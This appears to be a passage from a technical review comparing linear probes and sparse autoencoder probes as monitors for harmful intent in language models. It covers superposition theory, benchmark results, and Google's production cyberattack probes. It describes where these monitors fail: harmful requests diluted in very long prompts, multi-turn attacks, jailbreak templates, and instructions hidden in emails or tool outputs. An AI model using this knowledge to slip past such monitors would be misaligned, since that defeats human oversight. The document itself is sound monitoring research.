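Three concepts in two dimensions is an extreme case. Let m be the number of concepts, d the number of dimensions and k the largest number of concepts active at once (earlier, k was the number of latents in a sparse probe). Garg and colleagues asked how large d must be for a decoder to recover every concept from every combination of up to k of them. The answer for nonlinear decoders was already known from compressed sensing. Garg and colleagues proved a lower and an upper bound for linear decoders. The last column leaves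 out constant factors, so only the rough proportions matter.

| Decoder | Dimensions | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k·ln(m/k) | about 920 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) | about 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k²·ln m | about 138,000 |

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the nonlinear and the linear figures. If it were realistic to assume a million concepts with a hundred active at once, the model could store concepts that no set of linear probes could read reliably in all combinations. However, for concepts with graded strengths and a tolerated error of 0.5, the lower bound formally applies only from about 20 million concepts, so this example falls outside its range. A companion theorem for concepts that are simply present or absent requires only that k be smaller than √m, which is true here.

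The k² comes from the worst case, in which k other concepts all push a reading in the same direction. Each can then contribute at most 1/k of the tolerated error. Since the typical overlap of random directions is about 1/√d, reducing it by a factor of k takes k² times as many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/64, so a hundred other concepts active at full strength could together shift a reading by about 1.6. That is more than the full strength of 1 for the concept being read.

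Usually, though, some contributions are positive and others negative. Random contributions grow with the square root of their number, so the typical shift is only 10/64, or about 0.16. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a theorem. For a given set of active concepts and randomly chosen directions without noise, all m readings are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

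d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

The requirement now grows in proportion to k instead of roughly k². Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials in each of many settings, with up to 24 active concepts and 512 dimensions. A related approximation predicted the observed failure rates well when failures were rare.

With the constants included, the formula still requires about 15,300 dimensions for a million concepts, a hundred of them active, with an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. Most of those dimensions are needed to get all million readings right at once, whereas a monitor for harmful intent needs only one. For a single concept, the same argument shows that a probe in 4,096 dimensions is off by more than 0.5 at most 1.2% of the time. This result is much more encouraging for linear probes than the figure of 20,000.

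The result depends on the directions being random, and real models seem to place related concepts close together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps a decoder when they occur together but hinders it when the text is about Christmas in July. Unfamiliar data contain more of these unusual combinations. People who write jailbreaks may even search for them, which would make the worst case more relevant. Vompa concedes that the connection to how actual language models work "remains speculative".

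### Withheld combinations in synthetic data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial activations, for which they knew every concept and direction. They created between 50 and 10,000 concepts, gave the active ones random strengths between 0 and 1, and used a random matrix to compress them into fewer dimensions. The detectors' task was to identify whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5.

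In the training data, whenever concept 1 was active, the other active concepts all came from the first half of the list of concepts. When concept 1 was inactive, the active concepts could come from anywhere in the list. In the out-of-distribution test, concept 1 was always active and the other active concepts all came from the second half. Every concept in the test had therefore appeared in training, but concept 1 had never appeared together with any concept from the second half.

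This design also introduces a misleading cue. During training, concept 1 was always absent when any concept from the second half was present, just as fiction was a sign of harmlessness in the three-concept example. A probe that learned to treat these concepts as evidence against concept 1 would do badly on the test for that reason alone.

A control helps separate the effect of this cue from that of crowding. The researchers gave FISTA the true directions and trained a logistic regression on the strengths it recovered. This "oracle" had access to the same misleading cue but was still about 0.97 accurate on the unseen combinations at every size tested. The cue therefore has little effect on accuracy when the classifier receives well-separated concepts. A linear probe on the compressed activations can't completely isolate concept 1, so the cue becomes more useful to it.

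The oracle can't be used on a real model because nobody knows the true directions. The practical alternative is dictionary learning, which alternates between estimating the strengths with FISTA and adjusting the directions to fit. With ten active concepts and 5,000 training examples, it beat the linear probe on unseen combinations, 0.92 to 0.83, as long as there were no more than 500 concepts. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size, in line with Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark on real models.

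At 10,000 concepts, dictionary learning did worse than the linear probe, and its average correlation between recovered and true strengths dropped to about 0.3. The drop was similar for familiar and unseen combinations, which suggests that the method had failed to find the directions. Language models presumably have far more than 10,000 concepts, so sparse coding is not yet a practical replacement for probes. More data may help somewhat. With 100 concepts, dictionary learning's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, while most SAEs hardly improved even with 100,000.

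Accuracy also understates how well the linear probe did. Its AUROC on the unseen combinations stayed near 0.93 as the number of concepts grew. As in the three-concept example, interference moved scores across the threshold more than it changed their order.

The tests were also difficult for linear probes because the researchers used about as few dimensions as sparse coding needs, which was 47 for 100 concepts with ten active. If the concepts had random directions, the other nine active concepts would shift a probe's reading for one concept by roughly 0.25, half the distance from zero to the threshold. In 4,096 dimensions the shift would be only about 0.03. The synthetic results carry over to language models only if their activations are similarly crowded, and nobody knows how many concepts are active at once in a real activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, with ten million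 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, even sparse coding could guarantee a unique solution only up to about 185 active concepts.

DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent succeeded on unfamiliar jailbreaks. This would be surprising if new combinations of concepts caused much interference, so it is some evidence against severe crowding in the case of harmful intent.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

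An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions or because its encoder identifies the wrong latents as active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues named different main causes in different versions of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. In the abstract published at the UAI conference in August 2026, they blamed the encoder. They wrote that the error from its amortised inference outweighed all others, and that replacing the encoder with a search for the best strengths for each input helped substantially, even with the SAE's own dictionary. In the preprint revised on 7 October 2026, they blamed the dictionary and reported that the same replacement does not close the gap.

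The March preprint had already attributed the failure to the dictionary, as did the abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* for ICML, another machine learning conference. The later October text therefore does not simply reflect a change of mind after UAI, and the UAI abstract probably preserves an older interpretation. The October abstract also mentions experiments on real language models, which the other two conference abstracts do not.

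The main evidence for the later view comes from an experiment that kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. The recovered concept strengths correlated with the true ones at about 0.15 to 0.4, hardly better than with the original encoder, while dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95. Even a thorough search could not recover the concepts because the SAE's dictionary vectors had the right lengths but the wrong directions.

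TopK SAEs were an exception when there were fewer concepts. With 100 concepts, the dictionary of a TopK SAE achieved a correlation of about 0.87 on unseen combinations, comparable to dictionary learning. With 5,000 concepts, only 3% of the latents the SAE activated were correct.

The October version retains some of the older view, since its appendix reports that replacing the encoder closes part of the gap, especially on unseen combinations. The disagreement is therefore partly one of degree, but the swap makes the dictionary the more plausible cause. The encoder may still contribute. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and a function such as ReLU to linear probes lowers the number of dimensions they need by at most a constant factor, so a one-pass encoder could suffer from interference even with a perfect dictionary.

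Vompa tried multi-pass encoders on real activations, with mixed results. It measured how much the loss of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, rose on simple stories when an SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. With an ordinary TopK encoder, the loss rose by 0.100. Four rounds of refinement barely changed that increase (0.098), and sixteen made it larger (0.132). Another iterative method, matching pursuit, selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. It reduced the increase to 0.041. These results measure reconstruction on the kind of text the SAEs were trained on, so they don't show whether detectors would work better on new data.

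The same limitation applies to the real-model experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. They compared the methods on text classification with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but took the training and test examples from the same datasets, so these tests are in distribution. All the paper's evidence about unseen combinations comes from artificial data. Its proposal that a poor dictionary explains why SAE probes fail out of distribution on real models is still a hypothesis.

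### Does the model's next layer meet the same interference?

Ignoring normalisation, each neuron in the next layer's MLP also computes something like ReLU(w·h + b), which is a linear probe with a cut-off. In the three-concept example, a neuron with the probe's weights would output 0.3 for harmful fiction. If the model relied on that neuron, it would underestimate the harm too, and the probe's mistake would accurately reflect the model's own.

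Several neurons together can compute the strength of concept 1 exactly on all three pairs. If we write the activation as (x, y), that strength is ReLU(x + |y|/√3). One layer can compute |y| with two neurons, as ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y), and add |y|/√3 to x in the residual stream. A neuron in the next layer then reads the corrected value, which for the request to Max would be 0.6 + 0.52/√3 = 0.9, the true strength.

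Training pushes a model to learn this correction only if the training data require it. The probe's formula would be enough for a model trained only on the two training pairs. But a language model trained on crime novels has processed many examples of harmful intent in fiction, even if the probe's training set contains none. The model may therefore have learned to remove interference that still causes errors in the probe.

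Theoretical work shows that networks can compute with overlapping concepts, within limits. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that approximately determines, for every pair among m concepts, whether both are present. It needs only m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even if the input concepts are in superposition. They also designed "error correction" layers that let deep networks carry out long computations in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the number of neurons such computations require. Vompa also cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse coding. These results do not establish that trained language models compute in these ways.

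Garg and colleagues add that a layer with a few thousand neurons can apply only that many linear probes, so it can't read out a million concepts one by one and must be doing something else. If a model corrects the interference, it should detect harmful fiction that a probe on the earlier layer misses, and so should a linear probe placed after the correction. If the model doesn't correct it, it should underestimate the harm in the same prompts as the earlier-layer probe does.

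## Sparse autoencoder probes against linear probes on unfamiliar datasets

Nobody knows a real language model's true concepts, so researchers have to test detectors on labelled texts. They fit a linear probe and an SAE probe to the same training set and compare them on a different kind of text. Linear probes have usually performed better, but the margin, and sometimes the ranking, depends on the model, the SAE and the kind of distribution shift.

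### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using its activations at layer 20. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. Another 1,014 examples of the same kind formed the in-distribution test set. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that look toxic.

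The training and OOD sets also differed in how prompts disguised their intent. The researchers put some harmful requests into jailbreak templates, using four for training and two others for the OOD set. They also turned some harmful texts into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a text for training and listing synonyms for the OOD set. A detector that responded only to dangerous words would raise false alarms on these tasks. The label "harmful" describes the user's intent, not the model's response, so a request kept the label even if the model complied.

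The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. Single SAE latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. A k-sparse probe on about 20 latents matched the linear probe in distribution but was distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had expected the opposite from a good SAE.

One possible cause of the SAE's weaker performance was its training data. The team started with SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection, which were trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts rather than on real chats. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs on chats alone was no better. Resetting some latents so that they could learn something new did not clearly help, and neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data. Unfamiliar text was therefore part of the SAE's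 problem but probably not all of it, although the team warned that its measurements might be too noisy to reveal small differences.

### What a probe on the reconstruction shows

A k-sparse probe can fail because the SAE has lost the relevant information or because k latents are too few to express it. To separate these possibilities, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions Dz instead of the activations x, so that it could use everything the latents jointly preserve. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than that of a linear probe on the original activations.

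| SAE | Training set | In-distribution test | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The AUROC falls by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe on the activations misranks roughly one pair in a thousand, while the probe on the reconstructions misranks about one in twenty. A shortage of latents cannot explain this, because the probe could use as many as it needed. Some of what the linear probe needed on the new prompts was missing from the reconstruction or present in a different form.

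The same SAE barely lowers probe performance in distribution, and a simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for whether the prompt is a command. In the training data, all harmful prompts are commands, with activation (1, 1), and all harmless prompts are questions, with activation (0, 0). The SAE preserves only the second number. A probe on the activations adds the two numbers, a probe on the reconstructions uses only the second, and both classify the training data perfectly. In the new data, harmful and harmless prompts are each half commands and half questions. The probe on the reconstructions now has an AUROC of 0.5. The probe on the activations scores harmful prompts at 2 or 1 and harmless ones at 1 or 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The SAE discards the information about harm in both datasets, but in the training data the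 probe can still identify harmful prompts by whether they are commands.

It is also possible that the SAE simply reconstructs unfamiliar prompts less well. The two accounts make different predictions about the reconstruction error. A linear probe's score, apart from the constant b, splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·Dz + w·(x − Dz)

If the SAE always drops the information about harm, the second part should separate harmful from harmless prompts on familiar data too. If the SAE drops it only on unfamiliar prompts, the second part should separate them mainly there.

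*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports this split for one probe on another task. The reconstruction accounted for 26% of the probe's margin and the error for 74%. Removing the latents that best matched the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstructions but almost none on the full activations. Explaining that probe in terms of latents would have missed most of the signal it uses.

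However, a strong signal in the error does not prove that the latents lack it. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the error alone and were surprised that it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. They suspected that the sparsity penalty weakens the latents and so leaves a remnant of each one in the error. This explanation is less likely for the DeepMind result because Gemma Scope's SAEs use a design called JumpReLU, whose penalty depends on how many latents are active and not on their strengths.

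A good overall reconstruction score does not rule out such losses either. In many language models, a few extremely large values cause most of the variation in the activations to lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the direction accounts for a share w₁ of the total variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the overall unexplained share. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, w₁ is 0.70, so the factor is about 3.3. An SAE could therefore reconstruct information about harmful intent badly with little effect on its overall score.

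### Eight shifted test sets among 113 datasets

The DeepMind test covered one concept, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players or judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They used the base version of Gemma 2 9B, also at layer 20. With so many tasks and SAEs, some SAE probe was bound to win somewhere by luck. To account for this, they simulated a practitioner who picks the best of five standard methods on validation data and then measures it on test data, and they repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

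On the eight tasks with a shifted test set, the linear probe generally did better than the SAE probe. In three of them, the prompts were in a language other than English. Another three asked about historical figures, and the test set altered the spelling of the names or replaced the people with cartoon characters. The last two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Validation data from the original distribution cannot show which method will work best after a shift, so the researchers compared one linear probe (a logistic regression) directly with one SAE probe, on 300 examples per task.

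The team then tested whether the SAE probes had relied on spurious latents. For three tasks with poor results, they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the descriptions by relevance, taking the shift into account, and the team removed latents starting with the least relevant. If spurious latents had caused the poor results, a probe using only the most relevant latent should have done better on the shifted data than one using all eight.

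Pruning raised AUROC slightly on two tasks, by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. For the third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper contradicts itself. The main text says that AUROC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but concludes that the task needs all eight latents. That conclusion would follow only if AUROC had fallen. The appendix also says that pruning failed on this task, so "increases" is almost certainly a mistake for "decreases". With that correction, the three changes cancel out almost exactly, so the test gives little reason to blame spurious latents.

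The "living room" task shows a different problem. Its best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Removing other latents cannot fix this. None of the eight had an AUROC above 0.65 on the French data, and the one that scored highest on French, which o1 had ranked last, was described as representing laboratory equipment. Either that description was wrong or the French test set contained its own accidental cue.

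Most of the SAE's training text was English, so the French prompts were new to the SAE as well as to the probe. The linear probe did better on them, which means the English and French activations had something in common that the latent did not capture. This could be a concept of living rooms that the model uses in both languages, or a mixture of weaker clues, such as other words about houses.

### A more abstract concept

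*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a question can be answered from the available information. This concept takes very different forms, whereas a detector for a phrase like "living room" may need to do little more than match words. Three of the paper's five datasets, SQuAD, IDK and BoolQ, pair short passages with questions, which in BoolQ are yes/no questions. The fourth contains small equations, such as n = 17 and u = 38 followed by a request for n × t, which has no answer because t is unknown. The fifth contains questions about the ages of people who are either well-known actors or invented.

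The researchers trained the detectors on 2,000 SQuAD examples, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and its SAEs at layers 20 and 31. On other SQuAD examples at layer 31, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the linear probe about 0.9. Neither was consistently better on the other datasets, though both did well on the equations. A few latents matched the linear probe on IDK, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better than the best single latent on the other datasets.

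Heindrich and colleagues also searched for latents on each dataset separately, and each time they found one with an accuracy above 0.8 that the SQuAD search had missed. They conclude that the usual way of choosing latents can fail even if the SAE contains good ones, which is a fair criticism of any study that ranks latents on a single dataset. But this doesn't show that the SAE had a latent for answerability. With 131,000 latents to choose from, a search may well find one for repeated letters that works on the equations, or one for famous names that works on the celebrity questions. A single latent that worked on all five datasets would be much better evidence of a latent for answerability.

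The linear probes were also unreliable across training samples. The researchers trained ten probes on different random samples of SQuAD, and although the ten directions were very similar, their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. A training set determines a probe's direction only as far as its examples differ from one another. If all SQuAD prompts have nearly the same value along some other direction, the probe's weight on that direction is partly due to chance and makes no difference on SQuAD, but it can make a large difference on equations. So a single probe's good or bad score on unfamiliar data is weak evidence about the concept. Rewording the SQuAD prompt template had little effect on the detectors.

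### Results that favour latents

The main positive result comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect prompts about biological weapons. The classifiers used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of its strength at the last token. On synthetic test sets, they matched or slightly beat classifiers on raw activations. Their advantage was largest on a test set translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people, which were also new to the classifiers. The team described all these results as preliminary.

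Kantamneni and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair to raw activations because Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled each activation dimension separately, as they had the latents. A latent's maximum across tokens has a clear meaning if the latent stands for one thing, but a single activation dimension usually has no meaning of its own, and pooling can destroy the combinations that do. For example, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives a score of 0 to each of two tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Max-pooling them produces (3, 3), which scores 6, even though neither token had a similar activation.

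A better way to use the whole prompt is an attention probe. It has one direction, q, that determines how much weight each token receives, and another, v, that reads the concept:

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ)/Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation of token t, and the weights aₜ sum to 1. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat the usual last-token methods on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. Adding attention probes to the comparison lowered the max-pooled figure to 8.7%. These tests were in distribution, so they cast doubt on Bricken and colleagues' result for translated prompts but do not refute it.

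The two studies' results also differ on translation. The latents for biological weapons worked well in other languages, but the one for "living room" did not. Bricken and colleagues used a different model and deliberately trained the SAE on a large amount of biology text. Their classifier could also combine many latents, and a dangerous pathogen is a broader topic than a fixed phrase. Any of these differences could explain the different results, so it is risky to generalise from either study to all SAEs.

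Kantamneni's team was more optimistic at first. Their first post on the subject reported that SAE probes helped when training data were scarce or contained wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels explain why the later paper was "substantially more negative". On the noisiest datasets, for instance, SAE probes had seemed to win because the team picked the best method for each dataset using test scores. When they had to choose using validation data, as a practitioner would, they couldn't reliably pick the winner. Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing as the baselines improved.

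### Using latents to clean the data

SAEs are more clearly useful for inspecting datasets. In an early version of the DeepMind test, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, so only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team found other formatting differences, such as closing brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

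This cleaning helped the linear probe too. A linear probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned to use question marks, and might have failed on harmful questions. The reported linear probe AUROC of 0.999 comes from data that researchers had cleaned with the help of an SAE. A team without an SAE might have got a worse linear probe, unless it found the same cues in another way.

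Kantamneni and colleagues used individual sparse autoencoder latents to find flaws in datasets. One latent distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop while the human ones tended to end in a space. Another latent had an AUROC of 0.76 on CoLA, a grammar dataset, but many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent matched the vote more often than either a linear probe or a probe with 128 latents did.

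The team later found both problems using only linear probes. For the ChatGPT task, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the highest-scoring ones, which were mostly punctuation marks. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs much more convenient, because public websites provide descriptions of the latents. They also suspected that the linear method would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important.

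Finding a spurious cue is easier than deciding what to do about it, because a test set that shares the training data's accidental patterns will make the cue look useful. Bricken and colleagues removed their latent for academic formatting and retrained the classifier, which then did worse on most of the synthetic test sets. Several of those sets contained the cue, so using it had improved the scores. Removing the latent made no difference on the human-written prompts.

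### Newer models and SAEs

Newer SAE designs have not clearly narrowed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that probing performance improved slightly over time, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats results like these as a sign that the usual measures of SAE quality overstate how well SAEs do on practical tasks.

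Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, repeated the comparison on newer models and with a much broader set of shifts. The task was to recognise malicious prompts among about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for the tests. Fomin tested on each dataset in turn, using a probe trained on all the others. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. On unseen datasets, its AUROC dropped to 0.912, while a probe on the SAE's latents reached 0.838. The SAE probe could use all 131,072 latents, so its lower score was not due to a limit on their number. The table shows accuracy on unseen datasets for three models.

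| Model | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

On Gemma 3, with SAEs from DeepMind's newer Gemma Scope 2 collection, the SAE probe outperformed the linear probe. Fomin concludes that which probe does better depends on the model. But the reversal may partly reflect the choice of threshold. The linear probe on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, although its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. This suggests that it ranked the prompts well but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. An AUROC for Gemma's SAE probe would show whether it also ranks prompts better than the linear probe.

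On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the linear probe on 9 of the 17 test sets, but its average accuracy was 7.3 points lower. This was mainly because of one large dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where the SAE probe reached 26.1% and the linear probe 63.1%. That dataset accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 points. On Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE probe detected all the instructions in a dataset where they were hidden in the output of software tools, while the linear probe at the same layer detected only 28.7%.

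Fomin also tested whether shortcuts explain the drop on unseen datasets. A latent counted as a shortcut if leaving out a single dataset cut its weight in the probe by more than half or reversed its sign. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most important latents were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 of 50 on Gemma 3. Removing them lowered AUROC on Llama by only 0.001 and raised accuracy on Gemma by 0.7 points. Other latents apparently supplied the same cues, which is plausible because a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using the latents, compared with 89.1% using the raw activations. These results don't support the early hope that latents would be less prone to accidental cues.

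### The choice of layer

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because linear methods did best there on average. A commenter on their post objected that this favours linear probes. The model may represent a concept with a few features at layer 12, say, but not at layer 20. A linear probe can still work at layer 20 by combining many features that are weakly related to the concept, but a sparse probe cannot, even with a perfect SAE. The commenter added that some tasks may depend on many features at every layer, and that others may depend on something the model never represents linearly, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A respondent agreed that the choice of layer somewhat favours linear probes but expected it to make little difference.

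Later results suggest that the choice of layer can matter a great deal on unfamiliar data. In the study of answerability, both kinds of detector were generally worse at layer 20 than at layer 31. Fomin's linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected the instructions hidden in emails, code and tables with an accuracy of 59.9% at layer 27 and 14.2% at layer 25. We don't yet know whether SAE probes would gain more than linear probes if researchers could choose any layer. In a fair test, researchers would use validation data to choose among several layers for each method.

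### Which explanations the comparisons can separate

In the reconstruction test for harmful intent, a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction did worse than one on the activations, which makes a faulty dictionary more plausible. Such faults are common even in synthetic data, where the concepts are known to exist. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes identified known features with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. However, SAE training takes no account of what the model uses, so the information about harmful intent that the SAE lost could be central to the model's decisions or irrelevant to them.

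Both kinds of detector failed erratically on answerability, and these failures have more possible explanations. The probe may have learned a cue specific to SQuAD, or the model may encode answerability differently for equations and passages. The model may also have no general concept of answerability, only separate concepts for unknown variables and unfamiliar names. All three explanations are compatible with finding latents that work well on each dataset separately.

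Fomin's data come closest to a comparison between frozen and pooled probes. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked almost perfectly, so the encodings cannot conflict badly. But 11 of the 17 test sets contained only malicious or only harmless examples, so a probe can succeed on those just by recognising the dataset. The result therefore does not show that a single direction for malicious intent works across all the datasets.

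None of these probe scores can establish whether the model lacks a concept. In the DeepMind test, for example, they do not show whether Gemma also failed to recognise the harm in the prompts that the SAE probe missed.

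## Probes used as monitors in working systems

The laboratory comparisons mostly used short texts and a fixed model. A company that monitors real traffic also has to handle prompts as long as several books, and it replaces its models often. A probe that did well in the laboratory can fail on longer prompts or on a new model.

### Long prompts at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The DeepMind team trained them on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The test data included prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request before, after or between large collections of code. It also included conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns.

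The simplest probe gives every token a linear score and averages the scores. It missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 3 each, and each token of ordinary code scores −0.1. With 1,000 tokens of code, the average is 0.18, so a probe with a threshold of zero catches the attack. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −0.1 and the probe misses it, although the harmful tokens score as high as before.

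An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but enough code can still outweigh a harmful request. If each harmful token has 100 times the weight of a code token, the request has 91% of the total weight in the shorter prompt and only 1.1% in the longer one. DeepMind's attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 triggers one 59% of the time. One of DeepMind's probes of this type flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

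The team chose a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Distant code cannot dilute a window's average, and a single stray token has less influence. The table compares this design with other detectors, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself prompted to classify the input.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, multi-turn |
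|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

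The first two rows are the most informative about the model's concepts. Both probes learn their linear direction in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. The second takes the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. It catches nearly all the long attacks, so the direction must still pick out harmful tokens in a very long prompt. The first probe's 99% failure came from its averaging, and is not evidence that Gemini loses track of harmful intent among so much code.

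Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it took 22 times as much compute. The window design achieved similar results when trained only on short examples. Neither change helped much with multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe still missed more than a quarter of them. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the probe may have had too few examples. The model itself may also be slow to recognise an intention that emerges over several turns. One linear probe missed only 5.41% of these attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations.

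All these rates depend on the thresholds, which the team set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Under an earlier weighting of fifty to one, the selected probe missed 9.96% of the long attacks and 39.38% of the multi-turn ones.

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, which came largely from real users, but the miss rates were measured on attacks that experts curated or the team generated. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini service. The paper recommends pairing a probe with a language model that decides the uncertain cases. When the selected probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone.

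### How varied the training data must be

The DeepMind team concluded that probes need varied training data as well as a good design. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) found that the amount of variety needed depends on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. On real examples, the typical AUROC was 0.87 for recognising high-stakes situations, 0.75 for recognising replies that could injure someone and 0.59 for judging whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

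Within a single kind of conversation, instruction following was not much harder to learn than the other two concepts. For all three, a probe made half of its eventual progress with about 9 to 17 real examples of the right kind. But examples of unjustified refusals barely helped a probe recognise replies that contradict a document. The model may have separate concepts for these failures, or each probe may have learned cues specific to its examples. Either way, a developer would have to collect examples of nearly every kind of failure.

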